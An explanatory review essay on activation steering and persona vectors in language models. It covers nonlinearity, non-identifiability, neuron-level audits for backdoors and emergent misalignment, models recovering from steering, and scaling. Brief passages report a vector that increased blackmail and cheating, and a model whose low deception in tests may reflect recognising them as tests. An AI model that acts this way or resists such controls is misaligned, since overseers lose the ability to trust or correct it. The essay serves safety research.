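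A probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. A graded effect shows that scaling works over the range tested, but the effect may change beyond that range.

Every layer writes to the residual stream by adding to it, so the architecture guarantees that the layers' contributions add up. But steering depends on how later layers respond to that sum, and their response isn't guaranteed to be proportional, because they process it with nonlinear functions.

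In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) starts from the observation that the same steering vector can work on one sample and fail on another, although the linear hypothesis predicts one direction that works everywhere. Gao instead proposes a central axis surrounded by sectors, only some of which are sensitive to steering. A good average score could therefore hide many replies that steering left unchanged.

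### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt's first experiment tests whether scaling a direction changes the intensity of a trait. He found a single direction and four coefficients, each of which steers a language model towards a different task and only that task. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative tone. If the vector's length represented intensity, a larger coefficient would have produced more of the same behaviour rather than a different task.

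The second experiment tests whether adding two steering vectors combines their effects. Hewitt found two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

An invented example shows how ordinary parts of a network can produce the first result. Neural networks commonly use the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose later layers use an activation's projection p on some direction to compute two scores:

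politeness = max(0, p) − 2 × max(0, p − 2)

rhyme = max(0, p − 4)

Pushing three times as far in the same direction, from p = 2 to p = 6, lowers politeness from 2 to 6 − 8 = −2 and raises rhyme from 0 to 2. The larger push therefore replaces politeness with rhyme.

The second result could arise in a similar way. If a third behaviour depends on max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 5), a push of 3 along either direction alone leaves that value at zero, but both pushes together make it positive, and the behaviour appears.

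Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, the method that trains a network's weights. It adjusted the vectors to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output too much. One objection is that these vectors aren't natural. A persona vector is a difference between averages of activations that the model produced itself, whereas gradient descent can set every number in a vector freely and may find combinations that never occur in ordinary use.

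Hewitt disagrees that vectors found by gradient descent are less natural than averages of activations. He argues that they steer better and do less damage to the quality of the text. He also considers an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions a strange object, and says nobody has shown that it corresponds to a basic feature. He accepts that some definition of naturalness might exclude his counterexamples, and asks those who rely on the distinction to state and defend one.

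The point about averages is convincing, but the one about performance is less so. A vector can steer well because an optimiser found an input that the later layers respond to strongly, even if the model never produces anything like it. Measuring how far activations extend along Hewitt's direction in ordinary text would make the objection precise. If they never reach the lengths he used, his result describes states that the model doesn't enter on its own. That would only partly defend persona vectors, because steering with a large coefficient can also push activations outside their usual range.

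At least one vector found by averaging has shown a similar problem. When Sun and Zhang subtracted too much of their altruism vector, its effect on the model's generosity reversed. Damage from strong steering could explain the reversal, so this is a weaker counterexample than Hewitt's, but it suggests that vectors found without an unusual search procedure can also have effects that change with the vector's length.

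Zeng and colleagues tested addition on a larger set of averaged vectors. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, adding both vectors at full strength in the same layer. They called a result destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. This happened with some pairs of steerable traits, but never when the model already showed one of the traits by default. Adding two vectors also steers the model more strongly than adding one, so the total strength may partly explain the destructive results, as in the tests of combined writing styles.

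Hewitt's experiments therefore show that a direction can change meaning as it is scaled, and that adding two vectors that each work alone may not produce both behaviours. They don't show how often either failure occurs with persona vectors, and scaling may still work well over short distances. Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear, but recommends strong evaluations instead of relying on linearity. For a developer, that would mean testing every coefficient and combination they plan to use. Activation capping may be less prone to these failures than constant steering, because it often moves activations only a short way and back towards the model's normal range.

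### Two vectors for one behaviour

Hewitt showed that one direction can produce several behaviours. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many directions can produce the same behaviour. If so, a researcher can't infer from successful steering which direction the model uses to represent a trait. In statistical terms, the vector is non-identifiable.

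Suppose an activation has three numbers, and later layers respond only to the first two. Two researchers propose these steering vectors for politeness:

v = (3, 4, 0) and u = (3, 4, 12)

Adding either v or u changes the first two numbers by 3 and 4, so the model's output is the same. But v has length 5, u has length 13, and the angle between them is about 67 degrees. No test of the model's replies could show which is the "real" politeness vector. Any other third number would also give the same output, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

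The general proof replaces "the first two numbers" with a matrix J of slopes, which describes how much the score of each possible next token changes when each number in the activation changes. For a small push:

change in scores ≈ c · Jv

If J maps a vector n to zero, then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. More data wouldn't distinguish the two vectors unless it included prompts that made the model respond to n. The proof assumes that the steering vector is small enough for the model's response to be nearly linear. This is compatible with Hewitt's results, which came from comparing vectors of different lengths, because a nonlinear response can be nearly linear over a short range.

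The equivalence holds for adding and subtracting vectors, but not for methods that depend on a projection. For the activation h = (1, 1, −2), the projection on v is (3 + 4) / 5 = 1.4, while the projection on u is (3 + 4 − 24) / 13, or about −1.3. A monitor would therefore report politeness if it used v and the opposite if it used u. Capping and deletion also use the projection, so their effect on the model's behaviour could depend on which vector a developer chose. A vector that works for steering may therefore not work for monitoring, capping or deletion.

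Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random perpendicular vector to a trait's steering vector changes its effect. They used vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and had classifiers score the steered text. They measured the difference in scores with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Across ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

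But the models' outputs differed. When the added vector was the same length as the steering vector, it moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. If later layers didn't use the added vector, the scores would have barely moved.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector to it. The effect of adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of replacing in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times in Llama. Much of this difference comes from how far each change moves the activation. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves it √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction.

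Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how much of the space has no effect on later layers is also indirect. They found that Llama's activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown these to be the same dimensions that later layers respond to. They also used only 200 prompts, so if each prompt supplied one activation, the method couldn't have found more than 199 dimensions.

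Another test compared vectors from the contrast method with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but text steered with them scored nearly the same (Cohen's d = 0.19). This would be striking if both vectors strongly changed the sentiment, but two vectors with little effect would also give similar scores. Cohen's d can't distinguish these cases because it compares the steered texts only with each other.

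The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the proof does, that vectors that differ in their overall effect on a model can have similar effects on one trait score. This still weakens the usual inference that a vector which steers a trait is how the model represents it. For example, the EPFL group's three "evil" vectors worked even though they pointed in quite different directions.

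Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested more directly whether steering vectors represent concepts. If a vector represents a concept, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should recover the latent for that concept. The paper tested this on 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder or its labels could be at fault, as could the vectors, but steering methods and autoencoders clearly give different representations of the same concept.

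### Talking about risk and taking risks

A trait such as willingness to take risks might be one thing inside a model or several. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with public weights while the models either filled in questionnaires about their attitude to risk or performed tasks that involved taking risks. The researchers kept the two activities in separate conversations and applied the same vectors at the same strength in both.

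They extracted vectors in nine ways. Some started from descriptions of a risk-taking personality, or from profiles on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion. Others started from the model's decisions in the tasks, or from instructions for the specific task.

Vectors from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests. They didn't change behaviour more than random vectors did in any of 40 tests, and stronger steering didn't help. Vectors from the model's own decisions changed behaviour in all 16 tests, typically by a very large amount, but left the questionnaire answers within the range that random vectors produced.

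Only the vectors from task instructions affected both, and the effect was weak. Much of it came from wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions associated with particular words, mostly words about quantity, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors based on the model's decisions.

This matters for persona vectors because researchers usually extract them from descriptions of a trait and judge them by how the model's answers read. For some traits, such as sycophancy, the wording of an answer is close to the behaviour developers want to control, since a flattering reply is itself sycophantic. The two are less close for an agent that handles money or runs code. Steering with a recklessness vector might make such an agent describe itself as careful without changing what it does. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector similarly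 made a model sound more forgiving but often act less forgivingly.

Some vectors drawn from text do change actions. Sofroniew and colleagues built their "desperate" vector from short stories, and it strongly affected blackmail and cheating. Stories may work better than personality descriptions because they show characters acting on what they feel, though nobody has tested that explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues also studied only one trait. It makes sense to test a vector on the decisions that matter and, where possible, to extract it from examples of those decisions.

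The same study provides some of the better evidence that vectors can be combined by addition. When the researchers added a vector that shifted behaviour to one that shifted self-reports, behaviour and self-reports moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. So two vectors can combine much as the linear hypothesis predicts, even though neither represents "risk-taking" as a whole.

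### Single neurons as an alternative

If steering can't identify the right direction, researchers could start from parts that the network already has. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron computes one number, a, from the current activation and adds a fixed vector, w, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream:

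h ← h + a·w

This has the same form as steering, with a coefficient that the model computes at each token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. Researchers can read w directly from the weights instead of inferring it from behaviour, but they still have to work out what it means.

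Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. This seemed to follow from superposition, the packing of many features into too few dimensions. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples. One neuron in an image model seemed arbitrary because it responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He also estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing such before-and-after figures directly.

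*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which reports work by Shone and Dunlap in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, supports part of this argument. It examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

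Other groups have found neurons useful too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats an earlier case study with neurons in place of learned features and gets similar results. It also notes that single neurons tend to be harder to interpret than the entries of a sparse dictionary.

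Shone and Dunlap tested how well neurons could detect harmful text and steer a model without any extra training. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones.

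In the case study most relevant to personas, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had learned one of three kinds of behaviour: backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger; emergent misalignment; or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output (subliminal learning). Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and used them to build audits that search the weights for hidden behaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

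This supports the view that unwanted behaviour draws on what a model already contains. It also avoids a problem with dictionaries built from pre-training text, which can miss functions that are new after fine-tuning. Every neuron exists in both models, so a new function could in principle show up as a change in what a neuron does. But fine-tuning could reuse separate neurons for sarcasm, bad advice and illegal acts without activating a single existing persona that connects them.

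A trait may also involve too many neurons for explaining each one to help much. The *Neuron Persona Library* records an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. This shows that the Assistant persona can be disrupted in many ways, but because the pushes were artificial, it doesn't show that all those neurons normally maintain the persona. In the Hindustan Times' report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises the related worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being sure their picture is complete, especially when its role depends on which other neurons are active.

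The way neurons work doesn't show whether traits are linear, either. The network scales and adds the neurons' output vectors, but each neuron's activity depends nonlinearly on its input. A direction that works over a limited range could be the combined output of many neurons, and its effect could change when stronger steering activates other neurons.

### An intervention can work when its explanation is wrong

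Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They tested 23 public models that developers had treated this way to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. These models did much worse on the standard multiple-choice test. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most questions that the original model had got right. The knowledge was therefore not gone from those 14 models, even though unlearning had lowered their scores.

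Claims about persona vectors should also be separated into claims about behaviour and claims about mechanism. A developer can test the behavioural claim that subtracting a vector reduces sycophantic replies by comparing replies with and without the subtraction. The mechanistic claim that the vector is how the model represents sycophancy requires evidence that rival vectors fail where this one succeeds, that the model uses this direction when it flatters someone without steering, and that the effect changes with the vector's length as the hypothesis predicts.

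A developer often doesn't need the second claim. If subtracting a vector at a coefficient of 2 makes a customer-service model less sycophantic and a broad set of tests finds no serious harm, the developer can use that setting for similar conversations, whatever the vector represents. The claim matters when the developer goes beyond what those tests covered, by doubling the coefficient, combining the vector with another, or treating a low projection as proof that the model isn't being sycophantic.

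## Do the effects hold in larger models and after further training?

A developer who has tested a vector on one model may want to use it on a larger one, or to keep training the steered model. The experiments so far provide limited evidence about either case. Most used open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, which take relatively little compute to run and whose activations anyone can read or change.

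| Intervention | Models in most experiments | Largest or most capable models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Steering while the model is running | 2B to 8B | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (sizes not public) |
| Activation capping | Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Preventative steering | 4B to 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | 7B to 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |

The 70B tests of the last two methods come from Riché and colleagues, who compared these methods with their own adapters. One of the two tasks was writing in a cipher, which isn't a character trait.

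### A model that corrects itself in mid-answer

Steering might work less well on a larger model if that model can get back on track while the steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested for this by deliberately steering five models off topic:

1. Ask the model one of 38 questions, such as how to calculate a probability.
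2. Choose a sparse autoencoder latent at random from those unrelated to the question, and add its direction at every token of the reply.
3. Set the strength separately for each latent, so that first attempts at an answer score about 30 out of 100 on average.
4. Have a judge model split the reply wherever the steered model openly starts again, for instance with "wait, that's not right", and score each attempt.

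A reply counts as a recovery if the last attempt scores higher than the first. In one example, a latent for body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and tried again. The new explanation was mostly sensible, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics, and the score rose from 0 to 75.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of about 4,900 replies. The new attempt was better in roughly half of those cases, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all replies. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, each recovered in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Steering the 70B model with contrast vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't limited to steering with autoencoder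 latents.

These rates exclude replies that drift back to the subject without saying so. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because the 70B model was trained differently from the others. It was also steered at a relatively early layer, with about 47 layers remaining, compared with about 24 in Gemma 2 27B. Having more layers after the steering may give a model more opportunity to correct for it.

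### What brings the model back

The simplest explanation for the restarts is that the model is responding to the off-topic text in its own answer. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B continue from the off-topic openings. The unsteered copy started again 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. So the off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering.

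Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the vector is still pushing the model off topic. In 447 cases of recovery, the text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5 for relevance. Under the same steering, its text scored 8.7 with no text to continue from and 30.4 with an on-topic opening as long as the correction. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

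The other half might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering. Selection could also explain part of it, because the researchers chose these cases for the model's recovery but didn't select the comparison texts for success.

There is some evidence that the model's internals contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or a different one. Setting these latents to zero cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random latents with similar activity didn't reduce it. But most of the recoveries still occurred, and the latents are a mixed group, so the researchers don't claim to have found a self-monitoring circuit.

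A prompt had a much larger effect. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

The experiment is only a loose guide to whether a model would undo steering that a developer had used to improve its behaviour. A reply about body positions obviously fails to answer a question about probability. Subtracting a sycophancy vector, however, should produce a frank reply that still answers the question, so the text would contain nothing for the model to correct. McKenzie and colleagues say that recovery from safety-related steering has yet to be tested.

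### Will steering stop working as models improve?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering methods using a single vector will fail as models become more capable. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the model stays competent. If more capable models can recover from stronger steering but still lose competence at the same strength as before, the range of useful strengths will shrink until none is left.

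The post tests this by trying to steer Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "owl" when asked "What type of bird is a caracara?" (It is a falcon.) The steering vector is the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The test also uses five simple Python problems to check when steering starts to damage the model's abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left their coding mostly intact, but the largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". On two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that changed the answer without much damage also shrank as model size increased.

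Steering a model to give a false answer is a special case, though. The post's writer suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so one vector can't easily override them. That would make it hard to change a model's answer from "falcon" to "owl", but not necessarily hard to make the model less flattering. Readers of the post also objected that it used the crudest form of steering, and that better vectors might still work as models improve. The writer accepted that the test was only a warning sign, but replied that safety would then depend on people continuing to find better vectors.

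The post also relies on the recovery in Llama 3.3 70B, which came out in December 2024 and wasn't among the most capable models even then. If that model can resist steering, newer ones might resist it more, but one model with a 3.8% recovery rate can't establish a trend. McKenzie and colleagues provide a little more support. They found that the prompt to stay on track had larger effects in larger models, and they cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrast vectors became less effective as model size increased in the Llama 2 family.

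Other results for the same 70B model count against the prediction. Capping reduced its harmful answers, and Herbster and colleagues' selective steering made a misaligned copy of it more honest. Emotion directions also had strong effects on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much newer but now a year old.

### The study that found larger models easier to steer

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, found the opposite. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers steered several open models with 512 concepts and found that newer and larger models were more steerable.

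Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the method in *Aggregate and conquer*. They train a predictor at every layer to tell from the activations whether a prompt involves a concept. Each predictor can be nonlinear, but they extract from it the single direction along which its prediction changes most. They then steer every layer with its own direction.

The two 2026 findings about size and the caracara test measured different things:

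| | Steered towards | Source of the direction | What the researchers measured | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | An unrelated subject | One autoencoder latent | Replies that openly restart and improve | More recovery in the one 70B model |
| The *Science* paper | Fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and favourite places | Predictors trained at each layer | Concepts that steering brings out in replies | More steerable |
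| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | A false answer | The difference between two words | Wrong answers given before coding suffers | Less steerable |

The first two rows don't conflict. A model can answer a question about probability in a gloomy tone, but it can't answer by listing body positions, so only the second kind of steering produces an answer that needs restarting. McKenzie and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength until the models' first attempts were about equally bad. This makes recovery rates comparable, but it removes any difference in how easily the models could be steered. A large model could therefore be both easier to steer and better at recovering.

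The caracara result conflicts more directly with the *Science* paper, but the difference in vectors may matter as much as the difference in models. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show that the extraction method can greatly change how many concepts are steerable. They used the same 512 concepts and changed only which token's activation they took from Llama 3.1 8B, choosing among the fixed markers just before a reply. Taking it from the marker that closes the reply's header, as the *Science* paper did, made 10.3% of fears, 99.0% of moods and 62.5% of personas steerable. Taking it from the marker that opens the header made 74.5% of fears, 72.5% of moods and 46.4% of personas steerable.

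Across all the concepts, the original choice of token gave a success rate of 49.3%. Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on its attention to the instruction that evoked the concept, raised this to 78.2%. Also changing how the predictors were trained and which layers were steered raised it to about 95%. Steering the 8B model therefore failed for very few concepts, although it had seemed to fail for half of them. Larger models may have looked more steerable in the *Science* paper partly because its extraction method suited them better.

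Other comparisons are also mixed. *Do No Harm* reports that Llama 3.3 was more resistant than Llama 3.1 to steering with concepts such as fairness and empathy on moral questions. *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports consistent patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B when both were steered towards styles such as professional or creative.

Coefficients don't transfer between models either. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covers 150 concepts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights, and one method needed coefficients over 20 times smaller in Llama than in the other two. Surface features such as emoji use were also harder to steer than more abstract concepts, which is mildly encouraging for persona vectors because character traits are relatively abstract. But a developer who moves to a larger model still has to extract the vector again and retune its coefficient before concluding that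 the model resists steering.

### What happens when someone fine-tunes a steered model

Developers can build some kinds of steering into a model's weights, so that it needs no extra step while the model is running. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is a direction of length 1, the edit is:

W′ = W − d dᵀW

The edited matrix produces the same output as before, minus the component along the direction d. Making this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream permanently removes d from the stream. This works because removing a direction is a linear operation, whereas capping is nonlinear and can't be built into the matrices this way.

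Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In some runs they removed or weakened the direction for refusal, and in others they strengthened a direction for brevity. They then trained the edited models either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring the answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

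| | Original model | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit.

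One might expect the training to have restored the deleted weights, but it reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. A small example shows how the behaviour can return while the edit stays in place. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score from an activation's projection p on the refusal direction and its projection q on some other direction:

refusal = p + b·q

The weight b starts at 0. For a harmful request with p = 3 and q = 2, the score is 3. The edit sets p to 0, so the score falls to 0 and the model complies. Training on a few examples of refusal can then raise b to 1.5, which brings the score back to 3 although p is still 0.

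Glass and colleagues infer that something like this happened, but they didn't trace the new route. They also didn't steer the retrained models again to test whether the old direction still affected refusal. If it doesn't, repeating the original edit won't work, and developers will need to find a new direction. Checking that the edit is still in the weights wouldn't reveal this problem.

They attribute the results to the training data, which contained refusals but little that encouraged long answers, so refusal came back more than length did. This explanation fits the three Llama models, whose answers stayed just as short, better than it fits SOLAR 10.7B, whose answers returned to their original length after supervised fine-tuning although nothing obvious in the data encouraged it.

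Refusal and brevity aren't persona traits, and the study didn't use preventative steering. The one-weight model used earlier to explain preventative steering suggests that the protection would last if later data were unrelated to the trait, because training on them wouldn't change the weight. If later training rewards the trait and nobody adds the vector again, the weight rises to 1, whatever its starting value. Protection acquired in one round of training would then not protect against bad data in the next, so a company that fine-tunes a protected model would have to test it again.

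### Do developers use persona directions in deployed models?

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that developers can find such directions in their own commercial models and use them for steering. Outside researchers mostly can't check these results because they have no access to the models' activations. UC San Diego notes that the *Science* team could not test its method on closed models such as Claude.

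Neither piece of research shows that any company uses persona directions to monitor or control a model in public use, but that isn't evidence that no company does. The place to check is a model's system card, where the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards.

A developer can also steer a model only during testing. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* is mainly about this use. If a model might recognise an evaluation, testers steer it to behave as if the situation were real, which is meant to make the results more reliable. By February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had shown little deception in its tests partly because it recognised them as tests.
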